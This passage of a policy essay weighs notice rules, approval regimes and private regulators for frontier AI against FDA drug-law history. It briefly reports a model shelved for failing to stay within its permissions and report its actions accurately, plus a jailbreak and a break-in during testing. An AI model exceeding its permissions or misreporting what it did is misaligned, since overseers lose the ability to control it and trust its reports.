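| One model has countless uses | Surgical mesh, which the FDA regulates by use | Probably, since any use could cause a scandal | No |
| Testing methods are unsettled | Early device standards | Slightly less, since drafters have no standard to adopt | No |
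| Companies use models before release | Thalidomide tablets given out for research | Yes, perhaps reaching back to training | No, if approval covers only release |
| Developers can switch off hosted models | None | Less | Yes, because officials can undo a mistake |
| Nobody can recall downloaded weights | The last bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide | Yes | Only with other countries' help |
| Few developers file few notices | The reverse of medical devices | Yes | Yes |
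| Models age within months | None | Mixed | No, if reviews take months |

### Approving something that changes

Under a rule like the one for design changes to approved medical devices, Anthropic would have needed permission in June to add the filter that fixed Fable's jailbreak. A regulator could exempt safety fixes, but it would have to distinguish them from updates that make a model more capable.

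Even an unchanged model can do more than it did in a test. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists "inference-time computation", the computing a model does while it works on an answer, among the advances behind the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Officials who test a model with little computing power may underestimate what it can do for a customer who uses much more.

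When an AI model has many uses, it is unclear what a regulator should approve. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that FDA-style checks work best on particular applications. A hospital can test whether a triage tool helps patients, but nobody can list in advance every harm the underlying model might cause. For the model itself, the institute thinks financial rules on systemic risk may be a better guide.

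This is good advice for triage tools, and existing regulators could handle many such products without a new licence. But a model's ability to break into computers isn't specific to any one application, so a regulator who checked only the applications would miss it.

### Easy recalls and impossible ones

In 1937 officials had to track down Elixir Sulfanilamide shipment by shipment. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every customer at once, as Anthropic did in June. If weak powers to act after a sale make it more attractive to require approval beforehand, easy recall should reduce the pressure for approval, provided officials have the legal power to order a recall.

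Downloadable weights are the opposite case. Once people have copies, the developer can't retrieve them even if ordered to, which makes a check before release much more attractive. Such a check is also harder to enforce, because a national approval rule can't keep out weights posted abroad. An international regulator might make enforcement easier. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that Hinton and Bengio backed the idea in an open letter in October, which also called for public disclosure of AI breaches.

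A requirement for approval before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. Drug law once had a similar gap, which Congress closed in 1962 by extending the FDA's control to trials as well as sales. A government that tightens AI rules after an accident in testing might likewise regulate training and internal use before it requires approval for release.

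Belfield compares preapproval of training runs to the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Companies plan a large run well ahead, so officials could review it without delaying a finished product. But officials would have no model to test, so they could judge only the company's forecasts, security and plans for evaluation.

Deciding who needs permission would also be harder for AI than for drugs. The FDA's control over a drug begins when a company markets it. AI Now points out that if developing AI internally were enough to make a company an AI company, Walmart would be one.

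### Forty files a year

The number of filings was the main practical obstacle to full approval for medical devices, but it would be much less of a problem for frontier AI. If ten developers each released four covered models a year, and each review took the 1,200 hours that the FDA once spent on a device application, the reviews would take 48,000 hours a year, or about 27 full-time reviewers. AI reviews might take far longer, but a government could afford even several times that many reviewers.

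*A Frugal AI Framework for India* notes that a threshold tied to the largest training runs may keep the number of regulated models manageable. That number may grow, though. AI Now observed in 2024 that the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations was just above every model then in use, and a fixed threshold covers more models as developers train larger ones, even if the law doesn't change.

Device notices never became full approval partly because there were so many of them. That reason doesn't apply to frontier AI, which has few important developers. Having so few also makes informal approval easier, since officials can quickly contact them all.

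Time is the harder constraint. Fable 5 was released on June 9. If a 180-day review like the FDA's had started that day, its deadline would have been December 6, more than three months after Fable 5.1 came out. Even a 30-day wait would have taken up over a third of the 84 days between the two releases.

Developers therefore have strong reasons to fight a slow approval law. They have equally strong reasons to satisfy officials who could informally delay a launch, because the model would be obsolete before a lawsuit ended. None of the eleven notice rules changed its default in its first ten years, but that record is less reassuring for frontier AI. Ten years of frontier AI will include many more product generations and chances for accidents than ten years of drugs did.

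### What approval needs

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a government licence that requires a minimum number of experiments and depends at least partly on their results. A registration that officials grant automatically would not qualify, and neither would a private conversation in which nobody says which tests count.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

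1. *The product is hard to define.* A regulator would have to decide whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ in their safeguards, need one licence or two, and whether adding a new tool requires another.
2. *The harms are deeply uncertain.* A drug trial can estimate how often patients suffer a known side effect. With frontier AI, experts may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone attach odds to them.
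3. *The risks can spread.* A dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it. A model can harm people who never used it, and a thief can copy its weights.
4. *Many parties share the work.* One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build the product, so no single applicant controls everything the licence would cover.

The second problem is less damaging to approval than it looks. Regulators could justify holding back thalidomide because they had too little information, and deep uncertainty would make refusing a model just as easy to justify. The problem is more serious when officials want to approve a model but can't explain what evidence would be enough.

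Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. They expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation, and they expect better evaluation methods to remove some of the obstacles. This is a reason to begin with notices and testing, but it also means their objections to approval could weaken over time.

### The case for a gate

The fullest attempt to adapt the FDA model is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. They interviewed 20 experts and judged large AI models to be at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous.

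Because the harms are uncertain, Stein and Dunlop would place the main check early. They would require approval before a model reaches the market, and a second approval for high-risk applications. They distinguish the point where a risk arises from the point where it begins to spread. A model's ability to write code for online fraud, for example, may arise in training, but it spreads through chatbots, leaks and other companies' products. By then, it may be too late to leave the problem to each of those companies.

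Stein and Dunlop would require developers to get permission from the beginning, whereas Belfield would start with notice. Their approval requirements would be light at first, with heavy disclosure, and only the standard of proof would rise as regulators learned what to ask for. A developer would have to wait for approval even while the test was easy to pass.

They acknowledge that compliance costs could favour large companies, that narrow medical tests may miss systemic risks, and that officials may rely too much on industry expertise. They propose funding oversight partly through industry fees. AI Now warns that the FDA's use of such fees gives companies leverage over their regulator.

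*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* also supports approval and draws on aviation, where regulators certify an aircraft's design separately from its production. It argues that an AI scheme would be more flexible than older ones because Congress could leave the details to agencies. That flexibility might help with rapid updates. But the Commerce Department's June letter was flexible too, and developers mainly complained that they couldn't tell what it required.

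In a podcast interview on October 6, 2026, Geoffrey Hinton proposed a stricter system in which developers would have to convince a regulator that a product was safe before releasing it, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Hinton said that drug companies spend around a billion dollars to persuade the FDA and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). A billion dollars is two years' revenue for the smallest company that California counts as a large developer.

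Hinton doesn't want to halt AI, which he considers too useful to give up. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that the idea appealed to him at a closed briefing for US senators. The meeting left him slightly more hopeful about politics, though he recognised that the senators who came were those already worried about AI. He guesses there may be only a year or two before the situation gets much worse.

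If he is right, waiting for a notice rule to become an approval requirement at the historical pace would take far too long. His argument supports requiring approval from the start, as Congress did for vaccines in 1902. But the forecast is his own speculation, and it doesn't provide the missing test.

### Better tests, but of what?

Testing has improved since these proposals appeared. In 2023, Stein and Dunlop found that oversight of OpenAI's GPT-4 lagged behind the FDA's in every respect they compared. By mid-2026, American officials were themselves testing leading developers' models.

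Companies have also begun to change release decisions because of test results. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after testing raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved at difficult tasks but fell short on controlling permissions and reporting its actions, according to IT之家. A regulator could plausibly have refused to approve the model on the same evidence.

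Testers can currently show that a model is dangerous more reliably than they can show that it is safe. For example, weeks of government testing before Fable's release missed the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found within days. A power to object therefore fits current testing better than a rule that makes developers prove safety. Officials who required such proof today would have to refuse nearly every model or accept weaker evidence.

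### What the 1962 law cost patients

Whether escalation would be a loss is a separate question from whether it would work. The best-known attempt to measure the losses from an approval law is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which estimated how many new drugs American companies would have introduced if Congress had not passed the 1962 amendments.

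He assumed that companies want a certain stock of drugs, which depends on the size of the market, and that each year they close part of the gap between that target and the drugs they already have. This gives the equation

$$n_t = a + bX_{t-2} + cP_{t-2} - kN_{t-1}$$

where $n_t$ is the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not sold before) in year $t$, and $N_{t-1}$ is the stock at the start of that year. $X$ and $P$ are logarithms of prescriptions sold and spending on doctors, averaged over three years centred on $t-2$, because development took about two years. Peltzman fitted the equation to 1948–1962 and used it to predict what would have followed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Companies actually introduced about 16.

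He then estimated what patients had lost. If doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before 1962, they would have learned from experience, and demand for those drugs would have fallen over the next few years, but it hardly fell. Peltzman put the waste at only $0.4 million in the first year of a new group of drugs, against benefits of $43 million. He concluded that the law cost consumers roughly $330 million to $400 million a year, equal to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions, though he warned readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude.

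The decline in drug introductions began before the law, which weakens Peltzman's estimate of the loss. Introductions fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman's equation explains that fall and predicts a recovery without the law, but it is based on 15 annual observations, and the size of the estimated loss depends on that prediction being right.

A comparison with Britain gives Peltzman some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. British companies were also waiting for an official answer by then, but they generally didn't have to prove that their drugs worked. This suggests that the American requirement to prove effectiveness reduced the number of new drugs more than the duty to wait did. Peltzman's own estimate can't separate the two effects, because Congress imposed both requirements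 together.

Peltzman's assumption that doctors learn quickly is more doubtful. Doctors had been prescribing many of the older drugs for years when the FDA's later review found them ineffective. But Peltzman also checked his result against expert committees' lists of recommended drugs for public assistance programmes, and the committees did not list a larger share of the drugs that had passed the stricter test. Illinois listed 31 percent of the new drugs from 1946–1962 and 27 percent of those from 1964–1970. In California the shares were 43 and 29 percent.

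### Harms avoided, delays and trust

Peltzman's 1973 article left out drug safety, which he discussed in a longer study. Later writers sometimes overlook this. For example, *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay against delays in medical research, cites the article as finding no measurable improvement in safety.

Thalidomide shows that a delay can prevent terrible harm, but it is weak evidence for the 1962 law, because Frances Kelsey held the drug back under the earlier law. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute (2024) argues that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide eventually if the news from Germany hadn't arrived first. Delay gives regulators this kind of warning only if people elsewhere are already using the product.

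Delay also does harm. Another Cato Institute article says that developing a drug cost $24 million in 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. For patients with a fatal disease, waiting can be worse than taking a drug that may not work. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites an analysis of pancreatic cancer in which the best statistical threshold for accepting a drug was around 24 to 28 percent, instead of the usual 2.5 percent.

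However, approval needn't always be slow. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that over half the products approved from 1980 to 2022 used at least one special designation or faster route. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought "unprecedented net benefits". The vaccine case is evidence against slow approval, but also that an approval agency can move quickly in an emergency.

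Approval may also help patients trust drugs they can't judge for themselves. AI Now notes that people travel to the United States to get medicines, and argues that the FDA's demands made companies find out how their products worked. Peltzman recognised that official certification could increase demand for new drugs, but he saw no sign of this in his data. Sales are a poor measure of trust, so his finding doesn't settle whether approval increases it.

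Drugs differ from frontier AI in two ways that matter for this debate. A patient waiting for a new drug may have no treatment at all, while a customer waiting for a new model can usually keep using the last one. A short delay therefore does less harm in AI, unless the new model could do something urgent that the old one couldn't. Also, Peltzman counted gains and losses to people who buy drugs. Much of the feared harm from frontier AI would fall on people who never bought it, so a similar calculation could show a large loss to customers even if requiring approval was worthwhile.

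The effect of licensing also depends on what it would replace. If developers could otherwise release models freely, a 30-day licensing process would delay them and their customers by a month. Under the informal system of June 2026, OpenAI waited 13 days without a published standard or a right of appeal. Licensing might be slower than that system but fairer.

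## How can notice rules for frontier AI be built to last?

A durable notice rule keeps working after a serious incident and after a change of government, without officials having to improvise. It can still include large fines and a power to stop releases, and legislators can still change it, as long as they do so by steps that developers could foresee.

By that standard, neither of the recent federal rules on AI was durable. President Biden's reporting duty ended on his successor's first day in office. President Trump's June order was ten days old when officials bypassed it and used export controls against Anthropic. The rule on share offerings, by contrast, survived the 2008 financial crisis and still worked during the 2025 government shutdown.

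An AI rule may soon face its first test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, 2026, and Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists two new bills on frontier AI security within a week of the disclosure.

### What should happen if nobody answers?

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing office, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed its deadline, the developer could "deploy without penalty". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that this rule would constrain developers least when the office was most overloaded.

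A worked example with assumed numbers shows how often that might happen. Developers file 30 notices a year, and the authority has 45 days to object to each. Each review takes 1,200 hours, which is what the FDA once spent on a full device application, and each reviewer works 1,800 hours a year. All the reviewers work together on one notice at a time, in order of arrival.

Reviewing the year's notices then takes 36,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 reviewers. If the notices arrive evenly, 20 reviewers finish each one in about 12 days. But rival developers may file together, and if six notices arrive on the same day, the same 20 people finish only three of them by day 45. Finishing all six by then would take 33 reviewers, although 20 are enough for the average workload.

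| Reviewers | Notices | If silence lets the developer release | If silence makes the developer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Six on one day | The office reviews all six in time | The last developer waits 44 days |
| 20 | Six on one day | Three models go out without a finished review | The last developer waits 73 days |
| 15 | 30, spread evenly over a year | Seven or eight models go out unreviewed, if staff drop expired files | The thirtieth developer waits about 134 days, and the queue keeps growing |

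Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In this example, one 30-day extension would let 20 reviewers finish all six files, but an office with 15 reviewers would start missing the longer deadline after about six months. An extension therefore helps with a sudden rush but not with a lasting shortage of reviewers. The law should allow only one extension, or officials could keep restarting the clock as drug reviewers did before 1962.

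Depth of review matters even more than the number of notices. If each notice took 20 hours to review, as old device notices did, one part-time reviewer could handle the year's work.

A hostile government can also exploit either default. If developers may release a model when the regulator doesn't reply, a president who dislikes AI rules can weaken them by cutting the regulator's staff, without repealing the law. Where developers must wait for a reply, a president can hold up a disliked company by having its notice left unanswered. Publishing the number of unanswered notices, and how long each has waited, would at least make both tactics visible.

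### A stop power that officials can use

Like the rules on share offerings and mergers, an AI notice rule needs to be backed by a power to stop the notified activity, with a standard of evidence that officials can realistically meet. EPA's asbestos ban failed partly because the standard the agency had to meet was so demanding. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic set no public standard.

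Anthropic's leaked bill is closer to the asbestos case. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that a federal court would decide "without deference" to officials or independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. One critic noticed that the bill didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

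Anthropic (2026) had offered more workable options in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. It suggested that an agency could act if a developer hadn't published its required tests, if the independent evaluator lacked access or qualifications, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Officials could prove most of these conditions with documents, much as the SEC can prove that a company left out an important fact. In an emergency, the agency could impose a provisional order that would lapse unless a court upheld it. But one suggested safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, which would rule out an order based on secret intelligence that no evaluator had seen.

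The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes different limits. Before suspending public access to a widely used model, the government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". It would have to send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. An expiry date would have helped Anthropic, whose restrictions had none. But if "ongoing" is taken literally, officials could not act on a dangerous flaw until someone had used it to do harm.

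Officials also need a power milder than a shutdown. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early. Without such a power, an official who finds a moderate problem can either ignore it or privately threaten a harsher measure.

Court review can help even when the government cites national security. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reported in September that a court had struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. But the Pentagon had acted in March, and a frontier model can be out of date within six months. The House's FRONTIER Act would give developers an expedited hearing at which the commerce secretary must justify an emergency order, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

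### Criteria, tiers and planned changes

The Atlantic Council wants the government to publish its criteria for restricting a model. The criteria would cover which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be, how much warning the company gets and how it can appeal. Some details of the tests could stay classified. China's published pass marks show that a government can tell companies what it expects without giving up control, although a public standard can still be a bad one.

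Risk tiers let officials tighten the rules for one kind of model without changing them for the rest, as the FDA did with surgical mesh. But metal-on-metal hips stayed in the wrong regime for decades because there was no deadline for moving them. An AI law could set deadlines for moving models up or down a tier, much as Congress did for one type of contact lens in 1990.

Legislators could also specify in advance when the rules should become stricter. OpenAI has called for governments to agree on "shared safety bars" for when AI development should slow or stop. A law might, for example, require only advance notice for most frontier models, but a 45-day wait for any model that passes a stated test of autonomous hacking. It might require approval only at a still higher level of capability, once evaluators have a test that gives consistent results.

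European chemicals law comes closest to a precedent, because it requires more safety data as the volume of a chemical grows, without the need for a new law. The other older notice rules offer little evidence about conditions of this kind. A government could also ignore such conditions after a shocking accident.

Conditions for introducing licensing are safer when based on capability than on past harm. If the third serious incident automatically brought in licensing, developers would have a strong reason not to report it. The first incident might also be too severe to treat as a warning.

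An emergency order should expire, because officials otherwise have little reason to lift it. A regular review is safer for the notice duty itself, since a duty that expired could disappear just because Congress was deadlocked. An expiring clause can also reopen arguments about everything around it, as happened when EPA's fees were renewed in 2026. Anthropic's framework proposes a review, at least every year, of the criteria that decide which developers the law covers.

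Some flexibility between reviews is also useful. Hashim complains that Anthropic's leaked bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Such a law might look stable until an incident it didn't cover forced officials to improvise again.

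### Who reviews the notices, and who dares to report

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for granting strong powers without properly setting up the office that would use them. Money may be less of a problem for that office than recruitment. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for an expert AI engineer's pay. At that rate, the example's 33 reviewers would cost $33 million a year, and Khan estimates that an earlier House draft implied funding of roughly $100 million. But Khan notes that the office would have to compete with industry for scarce experts, and Thomas adds that Congress doesn't pass laws letting civil servants earn $1 million.

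Industry fees could protect the office from budget cuts and shutdowns, but similar fees have made the FDA's device programme dependent on fast clearances. Thomas would charge companies that provide computing power instead of AI developers, so that no single developer would pay enough to have much influence.

The office will also need people to tell it about problems. The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to enforcement, so the thresholds for a review shouldn't depend on what developers volunteer. A waiver like the one for pilots could spare developers a fine if they promptly report an accidental breach, but not if they hide one.

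Anthropic's framework would also require anonymous channels for employees and ban retaliation against people who report in good faith. Khan points out that such protections depend on how the rules define what an employee may report, and OpenAI's blueprint leaves "severe risk" undefined. Outside researchers deserve protection too. Amazon's report on Fable led to a worldwide shutdown, and the next team to find a jailbreak might hesitate to report it if it expects the same result.

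### When federal law replaces state law

A federal law could leave a gap if it cancelled state duties before its own system was ready. Khan criticizes OpenAI's blueprint on these grounds, because it would override laws such as California's SB 53 although CAISI's tests and a certified group of assessors don't yet exist. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that the Great American AI Act, the draft that became the FRONTIER Act, was the best federal framework proposed so far, but that it was worse than nothing as written because it overrode too much state law.

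Congress could avoid the gap by ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty was working. For example, state reporting deadlines would continue until a federal office could receive reports, and state audits would continue until there were qualified federal auditors. Anthropic's framework goes further and says Congress shouldn't override state law at all without a rigorous federal regime.

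Courts can create the same gap. When a judge struck down the 2020 rule on modified crops, officials could at least restore the old system, though it took them up to three months. A federal AI law could provide for this. Its reporting and audit duties should remain if a court strikes down its stop power, and the state versions should apply again automatically if a court strikes down those duties. Without such a clause, developers might have no duty to report while Congress debated a replacement.

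### Auditing companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that AI rules should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. Drug rules can apply to the product because a drug changes little once it is on the market. Banks constantly change their products and risks, so many financial rules apply to the bank itself. The paper suggests, as an example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

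Critics argue that a threshold based on training compute soon goes out of date. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. Both improved their answers by using more computing power after a user asked a question. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A rule about models can also miss dangers elsewhere in the company, such as the theft of an algorithm or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

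Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach determines which companies a law covers, but not whether those companies need permission. The duties they list range from disclosure to the kind of constant supervision that nuclear plants face. They also acknowledge that a spending threshold could miss dangerous models from smaller developers if powerful AI becomes cheap.

In June 2026, Ball proposed a more specific plan in *What Should Be Done*. Congress would turn the state transparency laws into federal law and add audits by government-licensed private bodies. Ball prefers private auditors because they can pay more, buy computing power faster and perhaps win the trust of foreign governments. After a few years, their experience could also lead to common safety standards.

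A company that passed its audits might get protection from some lawsuits or easier access to government contracts. But Ball also mentions a version in which the largest developers would need a certificate to operate. That would license the company, though no official would approve its individual models. A government could move from the first version to the second by changing the consequence of a failed audit, without creating a new institution.

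### A private regulator on the Wall Street model

The second package is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an AI version on July 14, 2026. Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. By late August, a draft order to create such a body had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

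*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes Google's version. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. This escalation is planned from the start, but developers can anticipate it only if the rules define what counts as working.

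Thomas's more detailed plan would require models to pass a set of safety tests before deployment, even for internal use. The body would be a private non-profit, and its board is the plan's main defence against political change. Presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but they couldn't remove this board. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three.

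Industry influence is the obvious danger. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. They would use AI companies' money for shared testing equipment and keep it away from the people who define "safe". They would also tie each company's funding contribution to the access it gives to its models, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either one. Because testing methods are still immature, the body would certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model at one point in time.

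The plan also faces a legal risk. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Cato Institute notes that similar objections have led to lawsuits over the private body Congress put in charge of horseracing safety. Thomas tries to meet these objections by requiring a government supervisor to approve the AI body's rules and hear appeals. If a court rejected even that version, another office would have to receive the reports.

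### Fixing export controls, or starting with approval

The Atlantic Council's package, the narrowest, would keep notice voluntary and change how the government can stop a model. CAISI would review models, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. This would separate judging the danger from enforcing the restriction. The administration could adopt part of the plan quickly, but its successor could drop it just as quickly, so the council wants Congress to put the rules into law.

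Some people would require official approval before release from the start, instead of beginning with notice. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA owes much of its effectiveness to its power to keep drugs off the market. That power has lasted through every change of government since 1962. But drug officials had established methods for testing a product, and frontier AI has no equivalent yet.

| Package | If officials don't answer a notice | After a serious incident | Where a change of government could hurt it |
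|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and audits | The developer may release | Auditors investigate, but someone else needs a stop power | The government licenses the auditors |
| FINRA-style body | The developer may release in the voluntary stage, but not once passing is compulsory | The board can tighten its rules with the supervisor's approval | The supervisor can veto rules and budgets |
| Atlantic Council's reforms | The developer may release | Officials can issue a 30-day order | Parts not in a statute can disappear |
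| Approval from the start | The developer must wait | Officials can refuse or withdraw approval | Officials can stall applications or approve them too easily |

Audits and a limited stop power are the best combination for the next few years, because neither depends on proving that a model is safe. Auditors can check what a company did, and officials can act when they find a specific danger. Notice-and-wait could then apply only to the most capable models, where a few weeks of testing might reveal something an annual audit would miss.

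### What good design can't prevent

No legislature can bind the next one, so Congress could replace any of these packages after a disaster, as it replaced the drug rule in 1962. But a statute, unlike an executive order, can limit the next president until Congress changes it. The Atlantic Council accepts that a law wouldn't prevent a later administration from acting differently, but the law would give courts a standard to enforce.

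A more serious objection is that a stop power may turn into informal approval. Officials wouldn't have to use it if developers were frightened enough to ask for permission anyway. Transformer argued in the spring that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House over its Mythos model, but risked damaging an already difficult relationship.

The FRONTIER Act tries to limit such pressure by making its emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit doesn't cover restrictions made for other reasons. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable cited military-intelligence uses, and officials might choose a reason like that again. A stronger law would cover any order that had the effect of withdrawing a frontier model, whatever reason officials gave. It could also require officials to publish every request to delay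 a release, after a short interval if secrecy was necessary.

Even then, most developers might wait for a favorable answer. Companies selling shares have done so for decades, and the SEC still doesn't judge whether their shares are good investments. But a developer must be able to stop waiting, as Navan did in 2025, without officials punishing it for that choice.

People who want an approval requirement worry instead that a stable notice rule would delay a stricter law until it is too late. Drug makers in the 1930s hoped that a mild law would satisfy the public, and a federal AI law that overrode state laws could have a similar effect. Hashim fears that Anthropic's bill would use up a rare chance to pass something stronger.

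Written conditions for escalation are a partial answer because they let officials tighten the rules without waiting for another political opening. They work only if the dangerous capability shows up in tests before someone uses it. If a first disaster could be irreversible and testers were likely to miss the warning signs, a notice rule would be the wrong choice however long it lasted. Requiring approval would then be safer, but only if officials were willing to refuse models they couldn't show to be dangerous.
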